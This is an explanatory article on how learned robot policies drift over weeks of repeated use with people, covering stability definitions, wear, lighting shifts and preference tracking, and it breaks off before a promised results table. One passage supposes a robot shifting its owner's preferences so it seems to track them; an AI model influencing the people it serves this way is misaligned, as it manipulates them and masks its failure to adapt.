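# Long-term stability of learned robot controllers in repeated interaction with people, and how drift is detected

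## Learned robot policies and people who meet them repeatedly

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers long wrote it by hand, as a pipeline of separate modules for perception, planning and control. A learned controller, or policy, replaces much of that pipeline with one function fitted to data. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes robots as moving gradually from factory lines into homes, offices and shops. There, the same people may meet the same robot every day for months, and a robot that worked well when tested may work differently two months later. Drift is a lasting change of this kind, measured against the robot's initial performance.

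### What a policy is and where it comes from

Formally, a policy is a conditional probability, π(a | s), that the robot will take action a when it and its surroundings are in state s. *Robot Learning*, a tutorial by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), gives joint torques, joint velocities and gripper commands as typical actions, and joint positions and camera images as typical contents of the state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A small policy for one task may have 52 million parameters and a large general one 3.5 billion, according to *LeRobot*, a paper by Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) on an open-source library for robot learning. Many current policies draw each action at random from the probabilities they compute, so two attempts from the same starting scene can differ, and one odd attempt is not evidence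 that anything has changed.

Most policies are trained by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the robot's actions. Training then maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all the recordings, where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action a given the observation o and the instruction ℓ (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, the 52-million-parameter model, can perform well after as few as 50 demonstrations but needs retraining whenever the experimental conditions change.

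Reinforcement learning starts from a reward instead, a number rₜ that measures how good each step was. The return of an attempt is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The robot improves by trial and error, which is awkward on real hardware because early actions can be erratic enough to damage the machine and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Capuano and colleagues point out that for a task like folding a T-shirt, the practical choice of reward is often just a yes or no at the end, which makes learning harder. In practice, researchers combine the two approaches. Cadene and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning, helped by earlier demonstrations and human interventions during training, reached near-perfect success on hard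 manipulation tasks within one to two hours.

The large policies that now dominate research are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) writes such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ, g), where oₜ combines camera images with the robot's measurements of its own joints, g is an instruction in ordinary language, and Aₜ is an "action chunk", the next several actions computed together. The chunk in *Training in Deployment* (2026) is 50 steps long. A robot commonly carries out only the first part of a chunk before it takes a new observation and computes another. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that the vast majority of VLAs learned by imitation; much of the 2026 work adds reinforcement learning afterwards. According to Agia, these models remain sensitive to the shape, position and look of objects, the lighting, the rest of the scene, and the wording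 of the instruction. Most of these vary within a few days in an ordinary kitchen.

### An invented home robot

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers helps clarify the terms. A robot with one arm and a wheeled base works in the home of a person who lives alone. It runs a VLA that its maker trained by imitation. Five times a day, the person asks it to fetch and hand over an object, such as a glass or a pair of spectacles. In the first four weeks, 90% of its attempts succeed.

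Each attempt is an episode. It starts with the request, ends when the object is in the person's hand or someone gives up, and has an outcome. A session is one meeting between the person and the robot, with one or more episodes. For simplicity, the invented robot's five daily episodes count as one session. The reference period is the early period of use that later behaviour is compared with. Here it is the first four weeks, which include 28 sessions and 140 episodes, 126 of them successful.

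A takeover is any moment during an episode when a person corrects, helps or replaces the robot, such as by taking the glass from the gripper, nudging the arm or fetching the spectacles themselves. In the example, an episode with a takeover counts as a failure. Somebody has to set such a rule in advance, because otherwise a person who quietly helps more each week could keep the success rate at 90% indefinitely.

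The boundaries between real encounters are less clear. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) describe a conversational coffee robot that they ran in a university building. Its arm followed scripted movements, so the study provides no evidence about learned motion, but it does show that one session with people can include several episodes. One lunchtime, five members of a group placed five orders in 16 minutes, and one of them also stood by as a companion during three of the others' orders. The software opened a new conversation for each order, so counting orders would have recorded the group's single meeting as five.

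### Frozen and updating policies

The home robot's policy is frozen if the maker never changes its parameters after installing it. Freezing the policy keeps it the same as the version that passed the tests. It also avoids fine-tuning a deployed VLA again for every new setting, which *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) notes is costly.

An updating policy is one that its maker, or the robot itself, retrains or adjusts with data gathered in use. This often happens in rounds: the robot works for a while, people correct it, the corrections join the training data, and a new version goes out. *SOP* (2026) criticises the delay this puts between a mistake and its correction, and proposes updating a VLA continuously while robots work. *Training in Deployment* proposes learning within the same session. Takeovers then both indicate how well the robot is doing and provide training data for the next version.

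A home robot can also learn from data collected by other robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains one vision-language-action (VLA) model on the pooled experience of a fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which involved 96 robots, machines assigned to the same task share a policy but may run different versions of it during learning. A home robot trained this way could start handing over a glass differently because of what happened in other people's kitchens the day before, and the person it lives with would have no way of knowing why.

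Some systems are hard to classify as fixed or updating. *BEE* (2026) leaves a large VLA frozen and uses human corrections to guide the training of a residual policy, a learned correction added to the VLA's output. The robot's behavior still changes with data from use, so the system as a whole counts as an updating policy. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* is harder to classify. A person describes in one sentence what went wrong, and a language model converts the sentence into a short, fixed offset on the robot's movements. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the arm moves differently in every later episode. On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, the correction raised pick-and-place success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with the same object. A log of only the policy's version number would not show this change.

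### The closed loop

A robot policy runs in a closed loop, meaning that its output affects its next input, even when the robot is alone with a block on a table. If the arm swings a little wide, the next camera image is slightly unfamiliar, the next action may be slightly worse, and errors can compound.

When a person is involved, their actions also change the state the robot responds to. Suppose the home robot holds out a glass slowly, and the person, tired of waiting, leans forward and grasps it early. The cameras now show a hand much closer than in most of the demonstrations, and the policy computes its next chunk of actions from that image. The gripper might then open late, and the person might pull. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) models this as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), where the next state depends on the current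 state, the robot's action a and the human's action h. Long-term interaction then consists of N repeated interactions of T steps each.

In their model, the human's action may depend on the whole history of states and of both parties' actions, back to the first encounter. A VLA of the kind written above takes only the current observation and an instruction. The person can therefore remember every botched handover, while a frozen policy without a record of earlier sessions starts each episode afresh. This asymmetry matters a good deal over weeks, but the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves it out. Capuano and colleagues treat the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and action) as fixed, so the expected return varies only with the policy. If the dynamics include a person getting used to the robot, the same policy can earn a different return in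 week eight than in week one.

Sagheb and colleagues found evidence of this shift in simulated driving, though not in homes. Participants shared a road with an autonomous car over 36 trials. The car used a fixed model of the driver to plan moves that would slow the human down. Among 45 online participants, passing the car instead of yielding was more common in the last trial than in the first. Ten people using a steering wheel also made more progress along the road by the end. These ten had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so it is less likely that they had simply become better drivers. The study supports the claim that people's responses to an unchanging method of control can shift within a few dozen encounters. But because the car was working against the participants, the study is weak evidence about which way responses would shift when the robot and the person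 share a goal, as when someone at home wants the glass.

### One person many times, or many people once

"Long-term" can describe repeated contact with the same few people, as in a home, clinic or classroom, or a long deployment among mainly strangers. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of repeated contact in a British care home, which used the humanoid robot Pepper for about an hour a day over three months, mostly one-to-one. A museum guide may run for longer but meet mainly strangers, like the robot in *Learning on the Job* (2022), which led tours between 2019 and 2022 with long gaps.

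Steady average engagement means different things depending on whether a robot meets new people or the same people repeatedly. In a museum, new visitors arrive every day, so the average can hold steady for years even if every individual would have lost interest by a third visit. In a home, the robot meets the same people each day, so the average falls if they lose interest. Pineda and colleagues observe that most field studies look at isolated encounters or pool different users, and that little work follows the same individuals. Their robot served 108 customers over 12 analysed days, and 15 of them came back. The median number of utterances the robot responded to per order was six on first visits and 0.5 on return visits.

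Novelty wearing off may explain part of that. But return visits necessarily come later, and throughout the third week the robot ran in a terse mode that ignored speech not directed at it, which lowers the count by itself. Three customers also made 22 of the 40 return visits. The team presents these figures as description, not as a causal comparison. The robot recognised the customer on only 16 of the 40 return visits, so the researchers had to use video to identify who had returned.

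Studies designed to bring the same people back are usually short. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) noted that earlier user studies of people teaching robots had covered a single interaction. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults taught a pair of robot arms over three visits. Three visits can show people becoming better teachers, but they are too few to reveal much about how a gripper wears over a winter. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) reported that long-term studies with truly autonomous social robots were rare, since many researchers had a hidden operator control the robot. Studies with a hidden operator can show how people change, but they have no learned policy whose drift could be measured.

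### Why a test on one day cannot answer the question

Suppose the hypothetical robot's true success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, and an engineer watches its five episodes for one day. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 59% at the original rate. The engineer could therefore easily see no failures even though the robot now fails twice as often.

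The engineer could stay and run 100 episodes, which would estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. But that estimate would be for one afternoon, with that afternoon's light and arrangement of chairs, and a person who knows that somebody is watching. *Learning While Deploying* makes the general point that real-world deployment "is not a fixed test distribution". Drift is a change between dates, so detecting it requires episodes from more than one date, however many are run on the first.

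The robot, its surroundings, the person and, if it is an updating one, the policy can all change between one date and another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mention that force sensors lose calibration and suffer mechanical wear, so the home robot may come to grip a glass more loosely than its readings suggest. They also describe how furniture, lighting and clutter differ between private homes and keep shifting, with very little technical help on site. The person may learn the robot's habits, or injure a shoulder and no longer reach as high. These changes can happen at the same time. If a gripper begins to open late and the person learns to wait for it, the success rate may stay at exactly 90%.

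## What stability over weeks means

Whether the robot with the late gripper counts as stable depends on what must stay the same and for how long. Control engineers have an exact definition of stability, but they normally apply it to seconds of motion.

### Stability in control theory

An equilibrium is a state in which a system remains if nothing disturbs it, such as an arm holding a glass still at one point. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call an equilibrium x̄ stable if

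‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ γ(‖x₀ − x̄‖) at every time step k,

for every starting state x₀ close enough to x̄. The double bars measure distance, and γ is a continuous, increasing function that is zero at zero. A small push at the start therefore causes only a small deviation, at any later time. This is Lyapunov stability, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It does not require the system to recover: an arm that stays a centimetre to the left after a nudge can satisfy it. Asymptotic stability does require recovery, since the limit on the right must also shrink to zero as k grows.

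The usual proof of stability uses an energy-like function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If V never increases from one step to the next, the equilibrium is stable. If V keeps falling until the system reaches the equilibrium, the stability is asymptotic.

Real arms never settle exactly, because sensors are noisy and people bump into things. Engineers therefore ask for practical stability, which means the system reaches a band around the target and stays there. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) gives the formal version, called uniform ultimate boundedness. There is a fixed bound B such that, from any start within distance α, the system stays within B from time T(α) onwards. Starting farther away may lengthen the settling time T(α) but doesn't change B. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time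 Control* (2026) traces these ideas to work by Barmish and Leitmann in 1982 and by Lakshmikantham and colleagues in 1990. A definition of stability over weeks can take the same form, with a settling period followed by a band.

Learned policies do not automatically come with such guarantees. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the robot's surroundings.

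### Stable-BC: a stability condition for an imitation policy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, and its known weakness is compounding error. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) model that error as a dynamical system and train the policy to make the error shrink.

They split the state into x, which describes the robot, and y, which describes everything else, such as a puck or another car. The policy π(x, y) computes an action u. Let (x′, y′) be the current state and (x, y) a state from the demonstrations. The error z stacks the two differences, x′ − x and y′ − y. If the error is small, a first-order approximation gives

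ż = Az,

where ż is the rate at which the error changes. The matrix A combines the derivatives of the policy with those of the robot's dynamics f and the environment's dynamics g. The error shrinks to zero locally if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. With a single error coordinate, A is just a number a, and the error after t seconds is z(0)eᵃᵗ. If a = −2, a one-centimetre error falls to about 0.14 cm within a second. If a = +2, it grows to 7.4 cm.

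Training minimises the usual mismatch with the demonstrations plus a penalty for every eigenvalue whose real part is positive. This requires a model of g, which a robot working around people rarely has. Without one, Mehta and colleagues can compute only the top row of A:

A₁ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x) and A₂ = (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂y).

They penalise unstable eigenvalues of A₁ and the size of A₂, and assume that the environment stays within some distance ρ of what the demonstrations covered. Once the initial error has died away, the robot's own error satisfies

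‖x′ − x‖ ≤ (‖A₂‖ρ / ‖A₁‖)(e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1).

This bound grows exponentially with time and can be very loose. For one coordinate with A₁ = −1, A₂ = 1 and ρ = 1 cm, an error that starts at zero can never exceed 1 cm in the linear model, but the bound after five seconds is 147 cm.

Stability also conflicts with performing the task. Setting A₂ to zero would protect the robot's motion from any unexpected change in the environment, but only by making the policy ignore the environment, and an air hockey robot has to respond to the puck. Training therefore balances the penalties against accurate imitation.

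Mehta and colleagues ran three simulations and one experiment on a real arm. In the simulation closest to human-robot interaction, a car learned to cross an intersection shared with a simulated human driver. They then tested the car with the same driver, with a driver who ignored it, and from starting positions outside the training region. Stable-BC performed better than ordinary behaviour cloning in all three tests. It also needed fewer demonstrations to fly a simulated drone around obstacles, and outperformed ordinary cloning when a simulated robot had to find its goal from small images.

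In the real-robot experiment, ten people each steered a robot arm at an air hockey table for about two and a half minutes. The researchers trained separate policies on each person's data and counted consecutive hits, up to a maximum of 25. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of demonstrations, Stable-BC made significantly more hits. With all ten people's data combined, 1,200 seconds in total, the two methods scored about the same, though Stable-BC still moved more smoothly. So the stability penalty mainly helped when data was scarce. The participants only supplied demonstrations; in the tests, a researcher pushed the puck and the robot played alone.

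### Why this says nothing about week eight

In these formulas, the time t resets to 0 at the start of each attempt, and no term connects Monday's attempts with Friday's.

The analysis also treats as fixed several things that can change over weeks. The matrix A depends on the robot dynamics f at training time, and a worn gripper changes f. The distance ρ is an assumption about how closely the surroundings resemble the demonstrations, and the analysis doesn't limit how much ρ can grow as the person rearranges the kitchen. Convergence to the demonstrations is also useful only while they still show the right thing to do. If the person has injured a shoulder, a robot that reliably returns to the demonstrated handover height will hold the glass too high, so it could be stable in the control engineer's sense in every episode of week eight and still fail in half of them.

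Later theoretical work has the same limit. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds the largest gap between the robot's path and the expert's over one run of fixed length. Two other papers concern diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce an action. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, derive a stability measure from the variance of the demonstrations, for robots that act before the noise removal has finished. *Tube Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves practical stability for a policy whose fast actions drift by a limited amount between periodic corrections, all within a single run.

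*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, the error of simple policies learned by imitation must grow exponentially with the number of steps within a single episode, even though the expert and the dynamics are stable.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes. It cites a policy that made espresso for 13 hours without a break, a severe endurance test that still lasted less than a day.

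### Three properties across sessions

Stability over weeks needs its own definitions, with time measured in sessions. They could require at least three things to stay the same: the results, the robot's behaviour, and what the person has to contribute.

Performance stability concerns the results. Let Jₖ be the expected performance in session k, for example the probability that an episode succeeds under that day's conditions. Let J̄ be the average over the reference period. After a settling period of K₀ sessions, performance is stable if

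P(|Jₖ − J̄| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ for every session k > K₀.

For the invented home robot, J̄ is 0.90 and K₀ is 28, the number of sessions in the first four weeks. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the underlying success rate in each later session must have at least a 95% chance of being between 85% and 95%. The rate varies because conditions change between days, such as the light and which objects the person asks for. Anyone who worries only about decline can drop the upper limit.

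This condition applies to each session separately, so it allows some bad days. A robot that only just meets it will fall outside the band in about three of the next 56 sessions. If the days are independent, it has about a 6% chance of staying inside the band for all 56. A person who depends on the robot for medication might need the stricter condition that every session stays inside the band. Someone also has to fix K₀ and ε beforehand, because almost any decline can be counted as settling in if the settling period is long enough.

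Behaviour stability concerns what the robot does, whether or not it succeeds. Choose a fixed set of m situations s₁, …, sₘ. Let π₀ be the original policy and πₖ the policy in session k. Behaviour is stable if

Dₖ = (1/m) Σᵢ d(πₖ(· | sᵢ), π₀(· | sᵢ)) ≤ η for every session k,

where d is a distance between two probability distributions over actions and η is the chosen limit. One candidate for d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses to monitor software agents rather than robots. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. Suppose the home robot used to approach the person from the left 90% of the time and from the right 10% of the time, and now chooses each side half the time. The divergence is about 0.15.

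*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* compares a recent window of actions with actions from a reference session. This takes little effort, but it can't separate changes in the policy from changes in the situations it meets. If the person starts asking for more glasses and fewer spectacles, the mix of actions shifts even though the robot would respond to each request as it did before. Using the fixed set of situations avoids this problem, but averaging over the set can hide a serious change, because a complete reversal in one situation out of 20 raises Dₖ by only 0.05. That reversal could be in how the robot hands over a knife, so the largest single distance should have a limit too.

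For a frozen policy, Dₖ is zero by construction if the distributions describe the commands the network computes from stored images. But the arm may carry out those commands differently once a joint has loosened. Dₖ can capture this change only if the "action" in the formula is the movement the robot actually makes.

Stability of the human side concerns what the person contributes. Let qₖ be the share of episodes in session k with a takeover. The condition is

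ℓ ≤ qₖ ≤ u for every session k > K₀,

with similar bands for effort, such as how long the person waits or how far they reach, and for reliance, such as how often they ask the robot instead of fetching the object themselves. In practice, qₖ needs averaging over a week or so, because five episodes a day can only give multiples of 20%. The lower limit is there because fewer takeovers are not always good news. The person may have stopped checking the robot's work, or may have given up asking for anything difficult, in which case the success rate would go up.

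### How the three come apart

Suppose now that the maker of the home robot uses a more lenient rule and counts an episode as a success if the object ends up in the person's hand, with or without help. Success under this rule is stable, at 90% in both the reference period and week eight, but takeovers have risen from 5% to 20% of episodes. At 35 episodes a week, the person used to step in fewer than twice a week and now does so seven times. If every takeover ended with the object in hand, the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded unaided fell from 85% to 70%.

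Behaviour can also change while performance does not. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that, in a typical run of one standard reinforcement learning method on Atari video games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Most of that change may be unnecessary for improving the score. The figure comes from game-playing programs in training and does not carry over to robots in use, but it shows that a learned policy can change much of its behaviour with little improvement in performance.

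Such changes can cause problems even if the results hold up, because the person has learned to predict the robot. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) makes this argument about medical software. Over a year, a doctor learns that the program's advice is reliable for elderly patients and stops double-checking it. An update then makes the program more accurate overall but introduces errors for those patients. The doctor and program together can then perform worse than before the update. Similarly, a person who has learned to reach to the right for a glass may fumble it when the robot starts delivering it from the left, even if the new route is slightly better.

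The opposite combination, steady behaviour with declining results, is the usual worry with a frozen policy.

### What an average conceals

If a robot's weekly success rate falls steadily from 96% to 82% over eight weeks, by two percentage points a week, its mean is 89%, the same as for a robot that succeeds 89% of the time every week. An evaluation that reported only the mean for the two months could not distinguish the two robots.

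The definition of performance stability distinguishes the declining robot from the steady one. The declining robot averages 93% over the four-week reference period. With ε at five points, its lower limit is 88%, and it falls below that in week six. The steady robot stays within its band throughout.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes measures that take the order of events into account. One is based on the drop from one point in time to the next, and another on the drawdown, which is the loss relative to the best performance so far. Here the weekly drop never exceeds two points and is easily mistaken for noise, but the drawdown reaches 14 points by week eight. The measures were developed for training runs, but the arithmetic is the same for a robot in a home. Drawdown also reveals temporary losses. *Physical AI* notes that a good final average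 can hide skills that a robot forgot and later relearned, though a person living with the robot in the meantime would have noticed.

### When the robot ought to change

These definitions all compare the robot with a fixed reference, which is awkward when the robot is meant to adapt. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes how a robot can use repeated meetings to refine its model of a person's routines and preferences and to follow their changing needs. *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) gives the example of people who prefer a cautious robot at first but want it to focus on the task once they know it. Baraka and Veloso (2015), in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, include boredom and a taste for surprise in their models of the people a service robot meets. A robot that kept its behaviour constant would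 fail a user who is easily bored.

The alternative is to let the target move with the person. Let θₖ* be the behaviour the person would prefer in week k, and θₖ what the robot does. The robot is stable in this sense if the tracking error, ‖θₖ − θₖ*‖, stays within a band. Suppose the person wants the glass to approach at 0.20 metres per second in week one and 0.02 faster each week, reaching 0.34 in week eight. A robot that lags one week behind moves at 0.32 by then, which is 0.12 faster than its original speed but a tracking error of only 0.02. A frozen robot still moves at 0.20 and has a tracking error of 0.14. Against a fixed reference, the frozen robot would look more stable, even though the lagging robot is closer to the speed the person wants.

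Tracking error measures distance in behaviour, even if the person hardly minds the difference. Regret measures what the difference costs. If πₖ* is the best policy for week k, the dynamic regret over K weeks is

R = Σₖ [Jₖ(πₖ*) − Jₖ(πₖ)],

where Jₖ(π) is the performance policy π would achieve in week k. Static regret compares the robot instead with the single policy that would have been best over the whole period. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, explains that guarantees on dynamic regret are strictly stronger.

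The shoulder injury shows how static and dynamic regret differ. In weeks one to four, high handovers succeed 90% of the time and low ones 70%. After the injury, in weeks five to eight, high handovers succeed 50% of the time and low ones 90%. A robot that always hands things over low has zero static regret, because always using high handovers would succeed less often over the eight weeks. Its dynamic regret is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, because its success rate was 20 percentage points below that of high handovers in each of the first four weeks. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) recommends dynamic regret for robots that learn by imitation as they act, since each change in the policy also changes the situations the robot gets into.

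*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) states the standard result that, in the worst case, a learner's average dynamic regret need not fall towards zero unless the target's movement is restricted in some way. The usual measure of this movement is path length, P, the total distance the target travels. For bowl-shaped losses, a method that Zinkevich analysed in 2003 has dynamic regret of at most a constant times √(T(1 + P)) after T rounds. If the target travels three units in total and then stays put, the bound per round, ignoring the constant, is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. If it moves 0.1 units in every round, the bound is about 0.33 after 100 rounds and still about 0.32 after 10,000. A robot can therefore adapt to a person who changes and then settles, but it may always lag behind one who never stops changing.

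*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that shows a person two movements and asks which is better. Its method gives old answers less weight. Its regret bound is useful only if the number of preference changes grows more slowly than √T. If preferences change at a steady rate, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret.

The same paper tested the method on a real arm with nine men in their twenties and thirties. The arm carried an object over a table, and halfway through the experiment the researchers added a fragile object, such as a wine glass, to change what the participants wanted. The participants rated the final movement as closer to their wishes than the one from a method that weights all answers equally. The study shows that discounting old answers helps after a sudden, staged change, with only eight rounds of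 questions per method. The researchers did not observe anyone's preferences shifting over weeks of living with a robot.

### What a moving target costs

A fixed reference is easy to check because the maker measures and stores it once, and anyone can repeat the comparison later. With a moving target, someone has to work out every week what the best policy would have been. Comparing ten ways of handing over a glass, with 100 episodes each, takes 1,000 episodes. At 35 episodes a week, that is more than half a year, and the preference will have changed long before then. *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) adds that the learner does not know the path length either, so the size of the theory's allowance for change is also unknown while the robot is in use.

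In practice, the robot estimates the target from the same requests and corrections it learns from. If it misreads the person and follows that misreading exactly, its measured tracking error is zero. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes one way a robot can misread someone. A person trying out desk arrangements to find out what works has no settled preference yet, so a robot that treats each arrangement as a considered choice will infer the wrong preference. A robot can also misread a person when its model leaves something out. In simulations, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that omitting an outcome the user cared about sharply increased the error in the inferred preferences, and did more harm than including irrelevant outcomes.

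The robot can also change the preferences it is supposed to track. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a system's actions affect the person's future preferences as well as the state of the world. If a slow robot gradually weakens its owner's wish for a faster one, the tracking error falls even though the robot has not adapted. Whether that counts as success depends partly on whether the robot is judged by the owner's preferences in week one or in week eight, and no formula for regret can determine which to use.

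A reasonable compromise is to decide before deployment which parts of the robot's behaviour may adapt to the person. Handover speed, height and side may change, within limits and no faster than a stated weekly rate. Grip force, distance from the face and the success rate without help are still compared with fixed reference values. A robot that adapts its speed can then still fail a test in week eight, because most of the behaviour tested is meant to stay the same.

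## How performance drifts when the policy is frozen

A frozen policy computes the same action probabilities from the same input in week eight as on the first day. Its results can still get worse because its inputs may change or an action that used to work may stop working.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A simplified formula separates these two causes. Treat each episode as a single decision. Let dₖ(s) be the share of episodes in session k that happen in situation s, and let rₖ(s, a) be the probability that action a succeeds in that situation. The expected performance is

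Jₖ = Σₛ dₖ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) rₖ(s, a).

The policy π never changes, so Jₖ can change only if dₖ or rₖ changes. Statisticians call a change in dₖ covariate shift and a change in rₖ concept shift.

Suppose the hypothetical home robot succeeds at 95% of requests in daylight and 70% after dark. During its first four weeks, in summer, 80% of requests come in daylight, so its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. By winter, half the requests come after dark, and the overall rate falls to 82.5%. This is covariate shift, because the mix of lighting conditions has changed while the robot's success rate in each condition has stayed the same.

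In one example of concept shift, the requests stay the same but the rubber pads on the gripper wear smooth. The policy closes the gripper exactly as before, and more glasses slip. If success drops by ten percentage points both in daylight and after dark, the overall rate falls to 80%.

In real episodes, which have many steps, the two kinds of shift mix. Worn pads let a glass slip and hang at an angle that few demonstrations contain, so they lead to unfamiliar camera images too. The distinction also depends on what the policy can observe. The home robot's cameras can't show how smooth the pads are, but if a sensor measured the pads' thickness, worn pads would count as a new situation and therefore as covariate shift.

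### Worn, hot and miscalibrated robots

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, describe two ways in which the same command can produce a different motion. Let aₜ be the joint positions the policy commands, q̂ the arm's true positions, q the positions its sensors report, and δ a constant error. In both cases the arm ends up in the wrong place:

q̂ₜ₊₁ ≈ aₜ + δ.

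If the fault is in the joint's controller, the sensors still report the joint's true position, so the error is visible in the sensor data. If a joint sensor has lost its zero point, perhaps through wear, its readings are off by a constant amount. The reading matches the command even though the arm is in the wrong position, and the error can be detected only with the cameras. An error of two degrees at the shoulder moves a hand 60 cm away by about 2 cm, which is enough to miss the rim of a glass.

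The researchers introduced such errors deliberately on real arms doing four precise tasks, such as putting the cap on a marker pen. They ran 20 episodes per task and allowed up to six tries in each. The average success rate fell from 88.8% to 7.5% with the controller fault and to 5.0% with the sensor fault. Extra tries helped little because the policy had no memory of earlier ones and repeated its mistakes. These faults were artificial, but the team also moved a policy to two other workstations without calibrating them. Success at assembling a ring fell from 95% to 70% on one and 10% on the other. This test compared different machines rather than one machine over time, but it shows that ordinary calibration errors can be large enough to reduce success.

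Besides affecting a joint's zero point, wear increases friction and backlash, which is slack between gear teeth that lets the motor turn slightly before the arm moves. It also makes the joint bend more under load. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of wear on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A VLA called π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of episodes with a healthy arm, 55.6% when only the elbow had aged, and 29.5% when all the joints had. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) also found that the location of the damage matters. Its baseline policy succeeded 97.5% of the time on a healthy robot and collapsed when either of two joints near the base weakened, but weakening one other joint to any tested degree did not reduce success.

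Simulated wear is hard to convert into months of use. Lee and colleagues also tested a new arm and one that had been in use for a year. With π0.5, both succeeded in 43% of 100 episodes. But a separate policy had been fine-tuned for each arm on demonstrations recorded on that arm. The older arm was already worn when its demonstrations were recorded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an arm ages after its policy is frozen. The year of use also seems to have had little effect on how well the arm followed commands. The average error, on the paper's normalised scale, was 35.0% on the older arm and 32.9% on the new one.

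Heat degrades performance much faster. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) ran a frozen policy on a small real arm that had to lift an object. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials when the motors were below 45°C, in 15 out of 20 when the shoulder was above 50°C, and in 14 out of 20 when the wrist was hot as well. The two hot conditions differ by only one trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of wrist heat.

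*ROBOGATE (2026)* provides indirect evidence about worn gripper pads. It reports that a Franka arm's pick-and-place success falls to 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.49, and it recommends rubber-coated grippers. The study varied friction as a test setting, so it didn't measure how many glasses a pad can lift before its friction falls to that level.

Evidence from the same robot tested weeks apart is scarcer and mixed. Sagar and Senanayake report that the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, saw a sharp drop in success on two-armed tasks when they repeated their tests weeks after training, and attributed it to wear in a few joints. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) saw no such drop in *AutoEval*, for which they built robot stations that test policies around the clock. They repeated their tests of two policies on three tasks after two months and about 200 hours of operation. With 50 episodes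 per policy and task, no success rate had changed by more than six percentage points. Overall, the policies succeeded in 175 of 300 episodes the first time and 169 of 300 the second. If the episodes were independent, those totals are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four.

So two months of work need not degrade a frozen policy's performance. But Zhou and colleagues took precautions that few homes could match. They limited the force at every joint, taped the drawer to the table, and let the motors cool for 20 minutes after every six hours. The drawer had only light scratches, too faint to see in the images the policy received.

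### Moved cameras, changed light and rearranged objects

The best measurements of how changed surroundings affect policies come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark. It tested policies trained on the ordinary tasks, changing one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction. The modified benchmark contains 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and each evaluation runs every variant once.

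The table gives success rates in per cent. The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues, and the last from *ΔWAM (2026)*, which describes a policy built on a learned model of how the scene will change.

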